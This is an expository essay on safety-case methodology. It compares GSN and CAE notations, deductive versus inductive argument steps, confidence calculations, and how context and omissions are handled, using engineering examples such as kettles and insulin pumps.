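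The main argument for it is in Rushby's 2015 report. Suppose an author has an inductive step:

p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ suggests c

Rushby assumes that some missing condition, a, would make the step deductive:

a AND p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ implies c

If nobody can imagine a condition that would repair the step, he thinks the step must be a fallacy. If the author knows something about the missing condition, leaving it out is irresponsible. If the author knows nothing about it, nobody can estimate how much doubt it creates. So an inductive step either omits something the author should have written down or contains a doubt of unknown size.

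The weakest premise is that people cannot estimate a doubt whose cause they do not know. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 100 kettle designs that passed the laboratory test, and three later overheated, each for a reason nobody had foreseen. The next design might overheat for yet another reason, which the manufacturer cannot name, but about 3 per cent is a sensible first estimate of the risk. Rushby allows for something like this as a last resort, by weighing the evidence for an inductive step that resists being made deductive. He warns that doing this often would leave a collection of evidence without an argument.

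He also has a practical argument, which does not depend on that premise. Large cases are too big for anyone to understand as a whole, so reviewers have to judge them one step at a time. For a deductive step, the reviewer asks whether the claim must be true if the subclaims are. For an inductive step, the author has admitted that there is a gap. If the gap does not matter, the author could have called the step deductive. If another part of the case deals with the gap, the reviewer can no longer judge the step alone. Bloomfield and Rushby write that deductive steps leave doubts with "nowhere to hide", by which they mean that any doubt about the conclusion must be a doubt about a particular subclaim, side-claim or item of evidence.

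They do not require this from the start. While a team is still designing the system, it can add a side-claim that reads "something missing here" and leave it without evidence. The step is then nominally deductive, and the unsupported side-claim marks it as unfinished.

Steps from evidence to a claim need not be proofs. Rushby considers them necessarily inductive, because they go from observations to statements about the world. Several items of evidence may each support a claim to some degree, and together support it more strongly. Once their combined support passes some threshold, the reviewers treat the claim as a settled fact and use ordinary logic for the steps above it.

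Good evidence also has to distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby trace to codebreaking in the Second World War, is

log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Suppose 99 per cent of good switches would pass a test, but so would 90 per cent of bad ones. The ratio of the two pass rates is 1.1 and its logarithm is close to zero, so a pass is very weak evidence that a switch is good. If only 1 per cent of bad switches would pass, the ratio is 99.

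### The case for inductive steps

According to Rushby, the people who developed the first safety cases turned to Toulmin because they knew that nobody can learn everything that might affect a system's safety. Philosophers of science call a more precise version of this worry the problem of provisos. For example, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature unless something rigid encases part of it, or somebody is hammering one end flat, and the list of such exceptions is endless. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought this was a serious problem for scientific laws, though others have rejected his argument. In an assurance case, an author can never be certain of having listed every condition that a step needs, so it seems more honest to call every step inductive.

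Rushby replies that calling steps inductive gains nothing, since nobody can measure the unknown exceptions. He also thinks it has a bad effect on people, because the author of an inductive step allows that conditions other than those listed may matter. The author of a deductive step claims that the list is complete, which gives reviewers something definite to attack. Rushby admits that this claim is hubris as philosophy, but defends it as a way to get better reviews.

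That is a prediction about how reviewers behave, and he cites no experiment that tests it. His closest evidence is a study by Greenwell and colleagues, who found fallacies in all three published safety cases they examined. Different reviewers found different fallacies. This is a good reason to want more discipline, but none of the three cases used deductive arguments, so the study cannot show that deductive cases contain fewer mistakes.

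An author can also easily make a step deductive without improving it, by adding a side-claim such as "there is nothing else that could make the kettle dangerous". The claim above then follows, but all the doubt is now in the side-claim. Adding it helps only if it makes somebody look for other dangers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the word "deductive" loosely when it applies it to an argument that a system is safe because its makers followed recognised standards or policies. That argument is deductive only if everything that complies with those standards or policies is safe, and few engineers would accept this premise if they saw it written down.

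Another objection is that subclaims strong enough to guarantee the claim may be hard to support with evidence. An author might do better with weaker subclaims that have excellent evidence, even if they only make the claim likely. Rushby calls this a false dilemma. He thinks the maker should change the system's design if neither version is satisfactory. That is good advice for a kettle that is still being designed, but many systems already exist when someone writes their safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the author then has to find reasons to believe the system is safe, and that this may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning.

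Some researchers would move further from ordinary logic and use defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until someone raises an exception that defeats it. An emergency doctor reasons like this when new test results change a diagnosis. Rushby thinks this is the wrong model for judging a finished safety case, because the doctor has to act on incomplete and conflicting information, whereas engineers who find a contradiction in their case should resolve it before anyone uses the system. He does accept defeasible reasoning for exploring objections while people are still working on the case.

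GSN's rules do not settle whether each step should be a proof. The Safety-Critical Systems Club writes that true supporting goals are "sufficient to establish" the goal above, which sounds deductive. But it uses almost the same words about the link between a goal and its evidence, where a logical guarantee is impossible, since a report on 200 kettles cannot guarantee anything about the 201st. For evidence, then, "sufficient" has to mean "good enough". For links between goals, it could mean either that or "logically guaranteed", and the reader has to judge whether the support is sufficient.

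### Confidence arguments

Authors who accept inductive steps often want to explain why a reader should trust those steps. Rushby finds examples in DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft. In the part about showing that the software's requirements match those of the whole system, two objectives address the match directly. Five others have a less obvious purpose, such as showing that the requirements are verifiable. Verifiable requirements can still be wrong, but people are more likely to notice the mistake, so this objective adds confidence without adding to the main argument.

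Almost anything might add a little confidence, so these claims tend to multiply. In a 2011 paper that Rushby quotes, Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon complained of "voluminous, rambling, ad infinitum arguments". They proposed an "assured safety argument", in which the main argument is only about safety and the reasons for trusting it go into separate confidence arguments. They suggest that the main argument should cover the hazards and what the makers have done about them. A black square on a link in the main argument, called an Assurance Claim Point, shows that the link has a confidence argument.

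They allowed these squares in three places, and Rushby accepts only one of them.

The first place is the link to a strategy, where the confidence argument defends the inference. For the kettle, it might explain why dealing with electrical and heat hazards is enough to make the kettle safe. Rushby objects that the justification beside the strategy is meant to do this. A justification provides a warrant, and he thinks it is a mistake to confuse a warrant with a claim.

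The second place is the link to a context, such as a document that lists the kettle's hazards. Here Rushby relies on Graydon, one of the four authors, who recommends using context only to explain what a term means. If the context defines "overheat" as "reach 160 °C", the definition cannot be right or wrong, so there is nothing to be confident about.

The remaining place for a confidence argument is the link to a solution, where it might explain why the laboratory's thermometers were accurate. Rushby accepts its use here. Reviewers already weigh evidence by degrees, so it makes sense to add an argument that increases its weight.

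The Safety-Critical Systems Club did not follow his advice. When it added Assurance Claim Points to GSN in 2021, as part of an optional extension, it kept all three places and added another. An author can now put the square on a solution or context box to argue that the document is trustworthy, and on the link to argue that the document is relevant. The club also requires a confidence argument about an inference to cover all the links from a goal to its supporting goals, so authors should not put a square on a single link below a strategy.

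Its rules also partly answer both objections. A GSN justification is a bare statement with nothing beneath it, whereas a confidence argument can have its own goals and evidence for a doubtful reader to examine. A context can be a definition or a reference to a document. One of the Club's examples puts a square on the link to a hazard list, which can be incomplete. Rushby would probably say that the list's completeness should be an assumption or a subclaim in the main argument.

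Rushby also has a more general complaint, which the extension does not answer. Hawkins and colleagues wanted to make arguments easier to read, but he finds no guidance in their paper on how much a confidence argument contributes or when there are enough. A CAE side-claim is stricter, because the claim above does not follow without it. If a confidence argument is weak, the main argument still looks the same.

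### Calculating confidence

A deductive argument is either sound or unsound. If its subclaims are all true, so is the claim they support, but reviewers can be nearly certain of each subclaim without being nearly certain of the claim. If a claim depends on 20 independent subclaims and reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Reviewers who treat each subclaim as settled could easily overlook this.

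Manufacturers also want cheaper safety cases for less dangerous systems, and need to know how much confidence they lose by doing less work. Confidence here means a person's estimate of the probability that a claim is true. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a method for estimating the loss of confidence, but applies it only to cases that people have already judged sound.

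Their simplest example has one subclaim, that tests covered a program thoroughly, and a claim above it, that the program contains no unreachable code. The assessors are 80 per cent confident in the subclaim and 90 per cent confident in the side-claim. They put the inference from test coverage to unreachable code at 95 per cent. Confidence in the claim is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684

If the inference were strictly deductive, the last number would be 1. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer deductive inferences but accept that they are not always feasible. In 2015 Rushby argued that nobody can estimate the doubt in an inductive reasoning step, so the 0.95 looks like a concession, though a small one because this step is close to the evidence, where he had always allowed for degrees of belief.

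When a claim has several subclaims, the calculation depends on how they support it. The table shows Bloomfield and Rushby's results, without the side-claim, for three subclaims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
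| Each builds on the ones before it | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each deals with a separate and equal share of the possible problems | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.85 |
| One deals with everything that the others deal with | the highest of the three | 0.9 |
| Each deals with the same problems in an independent way | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

In the row where each subclaim builds on the ones before it, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidence in the later subclaims, given that the earlier ones are true. The last row applies when a team both tests a program and uses static analysis (software that examines code without running it), so a mistake has to get past both.

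The remaining doubt ranges from 45 per cent to 0.3 per cent for the same three starting numbers, so choosing the right row matters far more than deciding whether a subclaim deserves 0.8 or 0.85. A team that wrongly assumes its tests and static analysis are independent could make a mediocre case look excellent. Bloomfield and Rushby put that assumption in the side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence and static analysis gives 90 per cent, the combination gives 99.5 per cent, but 90 per cent confidence in the side-claim reduces the result to just under 90 per cent.

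The averaging row also needs care. Suppose the three subclaims are that the kettle will not cause shocks, fires or burns. If an assessor is 80 per cent sure that it will not burn anybody, they can be at most 80 per cent sure that it will cause none of the three, yet the average is 85 per cent. The average is correct only if the 80 per cent instead means that the team has ruled out four-fifths of the possible problems with burns. Bloomfield and Rushby define the number in this relative way, but an assessor could easily miss the difference.

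Bloomfield and Rushby had used simpler methods before. In 2020 they multiplied the confidence in the subclaims, provided that the subclaims were independent. Their 2024 paper offered a choice between multiplying and adding up the doubts, as in the first two rows of the table. In a note of August 2025, they stopped recommending either method for general use. The results were always very low for large cases and hardly depended on how the argument worked. An author could also raise the result by deleting part of the case. With the numbers in the table, multiplying gives 0.612 for three subclaims and 0.765 if the author drops the weakest one.

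The older methods are still right for some arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Barrett and colleagues, includes a claim that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer has to detect every new type of cyberattack within a day (48 per cent confidence), update the safety case within five days (81 per cent), and take the system offline within another day (56 per cent). Each stage assumes that the one before it worked, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying these figures is exact here and gives about 22 per cent. By their own rule, though, nobody should do this calculation, because a subclaim with 48 per cent confidence is not a settled fact.

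### The sceptics

In 2016 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases. They changed some of the numbers in the examples that the methods' inventors had used, and found implausible results for all 12.

One example argues that a system is safe because its makers have dealt with hazards A and B, which depends on the list of hazards being complete. With 85 per cent confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 89.5 per cent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence in the list to 0.01 per cent, which means being almost certain that hazards are missing, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this is absurd. Their own method multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete, so it gives 76.5 per cent in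 the first case and 0.009 per cent in the second. They would have rejected the second argument as unsound in any case.

In another example, confidence is high in 19 of 20 subclaims and very low in one, which barely lowers the average. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers would already have found that subclaim false. This is convincing when confidence in it is close to zero, but less so when confidence is 60 per cent and a busy reviewer has let the subclaim through. With 19 subclaims at 99 per cent and one at 60, the average is still 97 per cent, so someone would have to look at the separate numbers to notice the problem.

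Graydon and Holloway also showed that an author can raise the average confidence by splitting a high-confidence subclaim. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. Replacing the first with ten smaller ones, each at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because ten small tests would each deserve less confidence than one big test. Their own method offers a better answer, because it lets assessors weight each subclaim. If the ten pieces share the original subclaim's weight, the average stays at 72.5 per cent.

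Some authors also worry that numbers give a false impression of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers worried about how the seals would perform in the cold and managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. But they also mention that people interpreted the words "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They make only modest claims for their own numbers. In one worked example, a faulty program has a 33 per cent chance of passing its tests, and checking first that its specification is testable reduces this to 13 per cent. They say they made up the inputs. The useful result is that the weak point was the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct.

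Few practitioners seem enthusiastic. Diemert, Shortt and Weber reported in 2025 that the people they asked doubted a nuanced judgment could be "reduced to a number". Bloomfield and Rushby cite this finding and hope that simpler calculations, used alongside ordinary review, will change people's minds.

A similar objection applies to formalising the argument itself. A logic checker would not have caught all the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found, because those fallacies do not exactly correspond to errors of logic. Rushby, who favours deductive steps, is also sceptical about using formal proof tools to write parts of a safety case. He would treat a computer-checked proof about a program as one item of evidence, like the result of a calculation. In his view, the safety case should then argue that the formula means the same as the English claim, that the mathematical model matches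 the real program, and that the tool works. He also thinks people should write the argument, because people have to review it.

### Notations or people

Much of this disagreement is between people and only partly follows the choice of notation. Steps should be deductive in Assurance 2.0, but basic CAE does not require this. A GSN author who wants deductive steps can write the missing conditions as extra goals, and the standard does not forbid this.

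People also mix the two approaches. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) uses an adapted form of GSN but describes a special confidence argument as unnecessary there. Barrett and colleagues work with Assurance 2.0 and use the name Natural Language Deductivism, but they require only that deductive steps be valid and that inductive steps meet a set probability threshold. Rushby would allow such a threshold for evidence but not for reasoning.

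The notations still influence what authors do. The CAE blocks have a place for a side-claim in every step, so an author has to decide what to put there, while GSN's confidence extension lets an author leave the step as it is and defend it in a separate argument. An Assurance 2.0 author also has to mark any step that is inductive. Core GSN has no such mark, so one reviewer can read a link as a guarantee and another can read the same link as strong support without either breaking the rules.

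## How each notation records context and assumptions

Most safety claims depend on conditions. The kettle maker's claim might be true when the kettle is on a level worktop but false when it is on a tilted one, where the water runs away from the heating plate. GSN has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, with rules for how much of the argument each one covers. A CAE author usually puts this information in the text of a claim or argument node, in a side-claim, or in an "other" node.

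### What each GSN symbol covers

Under the normative part of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (Safety-Critical Systems Club [SCSC], 2021), a context or assumption linked to a goal applies to that goal and the whole argument beneath it. The author does not have to repeat it lower down, and nothing there should contradict it. A justification applies only to the element it is linked to, so an author who needs the same reason elsewhere has to write it again or draw another link to it.

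Suppose the kettle maker has one strategy for electrical hazards and another for heat hazards, and assumes that the kettle stands on a level surface. If the assumption is attached to the top goal, it applies to both strategies. If it is attached to the heat strategy, it applies only there, and a reviewer of the electrical argument should ask what happens when a tilted kettle spills water over its socket.

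Inheritance saves space, but it can hide conditions. For example, the goal "The cut-out opens within two seconds" might be true only on a level surface, a condition stated several levels above it. This gets worse when the argument runs over several pages. SCSC tells authors to copy the goal at the bottom of one page to the top of the next, but this does not copy the assumptions the goal has inherited. The rules are stricter for modules, which are separate parts of a large argument. By default, a module's interface must list every context, assumption and justification that applies to the goals it offers to other modules, including those attached higher up.

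Authors also choose the wrong symbol. SCSC's guidance, which is not mandatory, gives two examples, and in both the goal is for a system to fail less than once in a million years. In the first, the author puts the system's fault tree in a context node, but a fault tree is evidence and belongs in a solution. In the second, the context node reads "System has no common mode failures", meaning that no single cause can make several parts fail in the same way. The goal depends on this statement and nobody has supported it, so it should be an assumption.

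### Three readings of a context node

A context node can be ambiguous even when the author follows this guidance. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, uses an example from the first version of the GSN standard, where the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" has a context node that reads "Control System Definition". Graydon finds three things the author might mean by the node.

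For example, the node might refer to a design document, but the installers might have fitted a different relief valve from the one in the document.

| Reading | What the author has done | What the wrong valve does to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that must hold | Claimed that the system in use matches the document | One of its premises is false |
| A definition | Identified the system that the argument is about | It may still be sound, but it is about a system that nobody installed |
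| Extra information | Pointed to a document with more details | Nobody can tell, because readers may take different things from the document |

Graydon rules out the first reading, because the guidance tells authors not to use context for information that supports a claim, but finds the other two plausible. In his doctoral thesis, Kelly used one context node to define "sufficient" as meeting a target failure rate, which is clearly a definition. But the control system goal has a context node that reads "Operating Role and Context". The goal does not mention a role, so this looks more like extra information. Kelly suggested another possibility to Graydon, that the lower goals inherit only the understanding the node creates, not the document itself.

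The 2011 paper on confidence arguments that Graydon co-wrote uses context in the way he thinks the guidance forbids. One of its strategies argues over the credible hazards of an insulin pump, and a context node refers to a list of those hazards. The argument works only if the list is complete and correct, but no goal in the safety argument claims this, so readers have to find the claim in the context node.

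Graydon describes how this could go wrong when two reviewers divide up a large argument. The first finds a hazard list in a context node, thinks it merely explains a term, and sees nothing to check. The second, reviewing a lower part of the argument, thinks the same node claims that the list is complete and assumes the first reviewer has checked it. The system could then go into service with a significant hazard that nobody has dealt with. The example is hypothetical, and Graydon cites no accident that happened this way, but it is plausible because each reviewer is following a published account of what context means.

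### Context as a definition

Graydon proposes allowing only the second reading. Every context node would have the form "X : Y", where X is a term and Y is its definition, and readers would read the argument as if Y replaced X everywhere. In his revised pump example, "insulin pump" means the device in the design document "as shipped to wholesalers", so the argument is about the pumps people receive, not just the design. The strategy now covers "identified credible hazards", which means those in the hazard log. He also adds a goal stating that the log contains all credible hazards. That goal needs evidence like any other, so both reviewers can see that somebody has to check it.

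Graydon also forbids two definitions of one term from applying to the same element, which could otherwise happen because a GSN goal can have several parents. Suppose "The relief valve works during shutdown" supports two goals, and shutdown ends at 60 °C in the context of one and at 40 °C in the context of the other. The shared goal would inherit both definitions. Under his rule, the author would have to use two terms or draw two goals.

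Graydon lists six uses that authors might have for context nodes, including stating premises, giving background information and recording the circumstances in which they wrote the argument. Under his proposed definition, premises would have to go into other elements, and most general background would have no place. Some text would get longer, which he considers acceptable for the sake of clarity. He looked for uses that his proposal would not cover and found none, but he had very few published examples to check.

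OMG based a draft context element for version 2.4 of its metamodel directly on Graydon's paper and kept his rules on scope and conflicting definitions. But the draft also lets an author refer to a document instead of giving a definition, which again leaves some doubt about what the reader should take from it.

### Replacing context nodes with links

Rushby would go further and remove context nodes from the diagram, because he thinks they obscure the argument. If a node makes a claim or adds information that the argument needs, he would turn it into an assumption or another premise. If it only defines a term, he would replace it with a hypertext link from the term to its definition. He says context nodes make up more than a third of the control system diagram, but they are only six of its 22 elements. His figure is right only if it includes the assumption and the justification, which his proposal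 would not remove.

The German research institute fortiss, which makes the engineering tool AutoFOCUS 3, opened a ticket called *Replace the GSN Context node with links from words to contextual information* (2017). It closed the ticket four months later without recording in the ticket whether it had made the change.

One argument for making context visible is that it makes a safety case easier to maintain. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns that when authors leave context and assumptions unrecorded, working out the effect of a change takes "a significant amount of detective work". This is a good reason to record context, but not necessarily to make it visible, because a link also records it.

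A better argument for keeping the nodes is that some definitions limit the claim. If the word "shutdown" links to a definition that excludes emergency shutdowns, reviewers who think they know what the word means have no reason to follow the link, so they may accept a broader claim than the author made. Other context, such as "Operating Role and Context", does not explain any word in the goal, so there is nowhere to put the link. *Combining software evidence arguments and assurance* likewise gives the "assumed operational role" as something for context to make clear. Rushby could reply that conditions like these should be assumptions, which remain visible. That works only if authors can reliably tell a condition from a definition, and SCSC's examples of misuse suggest that they often cannot.

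Rushby's point about context that refers to a large document is more convincing. In one of his examples, an argument about software requirements depends on the computer that will run the software. If the argument refers to all of the computer's documentation, somebody has to review the argument again after every change to the computer. He would refer instead to a claim from another part of the case about how often the computer runs each task, for how long and at what speed. The argument then needs another review only if that claim changes. GSN allows something similar, since an author can use a goal from another module as context.

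### Context in CAE

Graydon says that his proposal does not apply to CAE because CAE has no context element. The closest equivalent in basic CAE is the "other" node. These nodes are not part of the logic, so an author could delete all of them without changing the argument. They work well for a note to the reviewer or a reference to the hazard log, but badly for a condition such as "The cooling pump keeps its power", because anyone who reads only the claims will think they hold without it. Adelard's suggestion to use them for constraints is therefore a little odd.

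Rushby's drawing of a general CAE step also has an optional box for information about the system, which he treats as a way to increase confidence in the step. He finds that descriptions of CAE do not explain which parts of an argument a name's meaning applies to, and seem to leave this to the software tools. If the word "shutdown" appears in two distant claims, the reader may have only the wording to show that it means the same thing in both.

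In the CAE blocks, a condition like the one about the pump would be a side-claim. In Assurance 2.0, an author who gives no evidence for it must mark it as an assumption.

### "Safe during shutdown" in both notations

Suppose a factory's control system manages a heated chemical vessel, and the system's makers claim that it is safe during shutdown. By "shutdown" they mean the time from the stop command until the vessel cools to 60 °C. They assume that the cooling pump keeps its power. They make a separate argument for shutdown because the operators switch off two alarms at that stage.

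| The reviewer's question | GSN | Basic CAE | CAE blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does shutdown end? | A context node beside the goal | The wording of the claim, or an "other" node | A more precise claim below, reached by a concretion step |
| What does the claim depend on? | An oval marked A, with nothing beneath it | The wording of the claim or argument node | A side-claim, with its own support |
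| Why is there a separate argument for shutdown? | An oval marked J | The argument node | The argument node |
| Do the conditions apply three levels down? | Yes, by inheritance | As far as the wording shows | As far as the wording shows |

A reviewer can see immediately from the top of the GSN diagram that the claim has conditions, and the shapes show which kind each one is. The basic CAE reviewer may have to read a long sentence, such as "The control system is safe from the stop command until the vessel cools to 60 °C, provided that the cooling pump keeps its power". But that sentence keeps its conditions if somebody copies it into an email, while the GSN goal, "The control system is safe during shutdown", loses them.

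Neither notation prevents the meaning of "shutdown" from changing partway down the argument. SCSC's guidance warns about this problem, using the word "software" as its example. If an author supports a claim about software with claims about application software, nobody may notice that the argument leaves out the operating system. Similarly, the makers could define shutdown broadly at the top, argue only about planned shutdowns lower down, and leave the top claim unsupported for emergency shutdowns.

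The word "safe" is also unclear. SCSC's guidance lets authors leave it undefined in the top goal, because the argument beneath shows what they mean. Graydon's pump example defines "adequately safe" in a context node that refers to the relevant standards. In the CAE blocks, an author would use a concretion step, for example from "safe" to "the pressure stays below 8 bar". That makes the definition part of the argument, so a reviewer can object that a vessel could stay below 8 bar and still leak.

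### What Version 3 changed

Graydon's paper appeared in 2014, the year the group reviewing the GSN standard stalled, according to SCSC's *GSN Community Standard Version 2*. A new working group took over in 2017 and issued Version 2 with the corrections that people had already agreed on. For Version 3, the group had more time to settle what context means, but SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) does not list a new definition.

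Version 3 still contains wording that supports each of the three readings. SCSC writes that a contextual statement "makes an assertion in the argument structure", which suggests a claim. It also writes that contexts "define or constrain the scope" of a claim, which suggests a definition, and that authors use them to declare "supplementary information". Version 3 also keeps the guidance against using context to support a claim.

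In Version 3, an Assurance Claim Point on a context node shows that there is a claim to check, but without the mark a reader still cannot tell whether there is nothing to check or the author has overlooked something. SCSC's summary of the changes also allows the mark on assumption and justification nodes, but the standard itself allows it only on elements that refer to a document or other artefact.

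A GSN author can already follow most of Graydon's proposal under Version 3, which calls for complete sentences in explanatory context. The author would write "The insulin pump is the device described in the design document" instead of using a colon, and would put any claim about the document in a goal. But readers cannot assume that a diagram's author did this. SCSC acknowledges that Version 3 does not clearly explain how its new features interact with the older guidance, and intends to address this in the next version.

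## What each notation lets an author leave out

When a strategy, argument node or definition is missing, a reader cannot tell whether the author left it out on purpose, just as with an unmarked context node. The rules of both notations allow such omissions. The guidance for both is stricter, but authors do not always follow it.

### Strategies and justifications in GSN

GSN's normative rules let an author support a goal directly with other goals. The Safety-Critical Systems Club presents this arrangement first and treats the strategy as an optional addition. Its introduction to the notation says that documenting the reasoning step "can be useful" and that authors "may feel the need" to give justifications. An author can therefore follow every rule without giving a reason for any step.

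GSN guidance recommends more than the notation requires. Authors should use strategies as often as needed to make the support clear, but can safely omit one that only repeats what the goals already show. They should add a justification if they think a reader might question the approach, and remember that every step has a strategy behind it, even if it isn't drawn.

So the author has to guess what readers will find obvious. In its advice on reviews, the Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that authors easily assume too much knowledge, since reviewers usually know less about the system.

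Even a clear strategy can leave something out. The guidance compares a strategy to the note a mathematician writes between two lines of working, and gives this example:

3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y

3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17

The note between the lines, "Divide both sides by y", makes the step easy to check but leaves out the condition that y must not be zero. If y is zero, the upper equation is true for every x and the lower one only when x is 3.4. In a goal structure, the lower line would support the upper one, which is valid because both sides can always be multiplied by y. But the reader has to work that out, because the author only has to name the approach in a strategy.

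Rushby suggests treating a missing strategy or justification as shorthand for some standard default. But nobody has written that default down, so readers may supply different ones. Suppose the goal "The insulin pump does not deliver an overdose" rests directly on "The dose limiter works" and "The overdose alarm works". One reader may think the alarm is a backup for the limiter, while another may think the limiter deals with software errors and the alarm with mechanical ones. If somebody later finds a fault in the alarm, the first reader will worry much less than the second.

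### Whether CAE allows the same omissions

Rushby thinks CAE is stricter than GSN. In 2015 he wrote that CAE does not "countenance" leaving out arguments or justifications, except that an author may attach evidence directly to a claim, which the method discourages. Adelard, however, calls the argument element optional. It says including one is often good practice, but an author may link a subclaim directly to the claim above if the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well.

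These statements are compatible if they describe different layers of CAE. Rushby starts from the general form of a CAE block, which has a justification and a side-warrant, so his statement fits CAE blocks. It also fits Assurance 2.0, which requires an argument node between any two linked claims. Adelard is describing the basic notation. A change in the rules over time is a less likely explanation. NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments*, a help page for the CertWare software, has the same wording as Adelard's description and follows an OMG standard as it stood in 2010, so the argument node was probably optional before Rushby wrote.

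Basic CAE and core GSN are therefore about equally permissive. In either, an author can draw claims with evidence at the bottom and no reasons in between. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* (Rhodes, Boland and colleagues, 2010) describes a general model of this kind, with boxes for claims and evidence, where the reader infers the argument from how the boxes connect. The reader can infer only that a claim is valid if its subclaims are, which doesn't help someone who doubts it.

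Leaving out the reasoning step can do more harm in basic CAE than in GSN, because a CAE argument node may contain a reason that the case depends on, as in Adelard's example about wiring that conforms to electrical standards. If the author leaves out that reason as too obvious, nobody will ask for evidence that the wiring conforms.

### Between a claim and its evidence

Rushby also observes that every solution in the GSN standard's example connects directly to a goal. GSN's rules do not allow a link from a strategy to a solution, so the author had no choice. In basic CAE, an argument node above the evidence is optional. In the CAE blocks, the evidence incorporation block takes that position.

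The Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends dealing with the problem through the wording of the goals. The goal directly above a solution should state exactly what the evidence shows. The author can put a more general goal above that one, so that the reader sees the gap between the two, as with the measured and useful claims in the CAE blocks. The guidance also warns against putting several solutions under one goal, since it may become unclear what each contributes, and suggests giving each its own goal. None of this is compulsory, so an author can still put the general goal directly above the test report.

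### Leaps of faith

The Safety-Critical Systems Club uses the term "leaps of faith" for steps that are too big for a reader to follow. In its example, the top goal is that an industrial press is acceptably safe to operate, and the only goal beneath it is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. Under GSN's rules, this diagram means that the cage is enough to make the press safe. The rules allow the diagram, but the guidance uses it as an example of what not to do.

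The suggested repair adds a strategy, "Argument by addressing all identified operating hazards", and a goal about the hazard of operators trapping their hands in the drive machinery. The cage then supports that goal. This makes the argument easier to follow, and because the diagram now refers to all identified hazards, a reader can also ask about the others. The fuller version of the example has two more. The plunger can trap an operator's hands, which the cage does not address, and the drive machinery can trap the upper body.

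Authors also make this kind of leap between a goal and its evidence. In another example from the guidance, the goal is that the plant meets a requirement for "defence in depth" (several independent protections), and the evidence is simply "Plant design". The design may well meet the requirement, but the reader would have to find out how. The guidance suggests adding goals that explain how.

The opposite mistake is to put too much into a strategy. Suppose the pump's maker writes "Argument by appeal to three independent alarms" and puts three goals beneath it, each stating that one alarm works. The argument may depend on the claim that the alarms are independent, because alarms that share a battery can all fail together. But no goal states that claim, so nobody has to support it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club calls such strategies "load-bearing" and considers them a common mistake. Its test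 is to remove every strategy and check that the flow of the argument is still intact.

That test would not work for basic CAE, where an argument node is allowed to contain a reason. An author could attach a report on the alarms' power supplies to the argument node, but basic CAE does not require this, and a reader cannot tell whether an argument node with no evidence needed any.

### Scope, unfinished branches and modules in CAE

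Basic CAE has fewer places than GSN for some kinds of information. One of Adelard's sample claims is "Design personnel are suitably qualified", which does not specify the qualifications. Adelard says that a claim may contain an explanation of its terms and scope, and its software, ASCE, also lets authors write a longer narrative for any box. So the definition of "suitably qualified" might be in the claim, in the narrative or nowhere, and a printed diagram may look the same whether the definition is in the narrative or missing.

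A GSN author can also leave out the definition, since context nodes are optional. But the Safety-Critical Systems Club advises authors to add a context node wherever a claim uses a vague word from a list that includes "appropriate", "effective", "normal" and "timely", but not "suitably". A reviewer can search the diagram for the listed words and check whether each has a context node.

GSN also makes it easier to tell whether an author left a branch unfinished on purpose. In both notations, a reader can see that a claim has nothing beneath it. GSN's hollow diamond marks the gap as deliberate, so a bare goal without a diamond is probably a mistake. Adelard's description of CAE includes no such mark. A CAE author can write a comment in an "other" node or agree on a colour with the reviewers, but someone from another company may not know the convention.

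Large cases need to be split into modules so that several people can work on them. According to Rushby, this requires rules about what a name means in each module and how the modules connect. He finds that descriptions of CAE omit these rules and seem to leave them to the software tools, which may handle them differently. An author who moves a case between tools could lose track of which module supports which claim. One such tool, ASCE, supports modules for both notations, and Rushby thinks its approach is based on GSN's.

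GSN's published rules for modules let an author hide a module's argument, for example to protect commercial secrets, by publishing only its interface. The interface lists the goals that the module supports and the conditions on those goals, so the reader knows that an argument is hidden and what it depends on. Rushby was not convinced that GSN's treatment of modules covered every necessary detail, but he was writing about the first version of the standard, and Version 3 developed that part considerably.

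### An insulin pump with a missing hazard

Suppose a company claims that its insulin pump is acceptably safe for home use. Its engineers list three hazards: the pump delivers too much insulin, it delivers too little, or the needle site becomes infected. They claim to have dealt with each one, and they have good evidence for all three of these subclaims. But they have not noticed that the battery can overheat and burn the wearer, so the main claim is false even though the subclaims are true.

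A reviewer cannot learn about the battery from any of the four versions of the notations below. A diagram can at most show that nobody has supported the claim that the list is complete.

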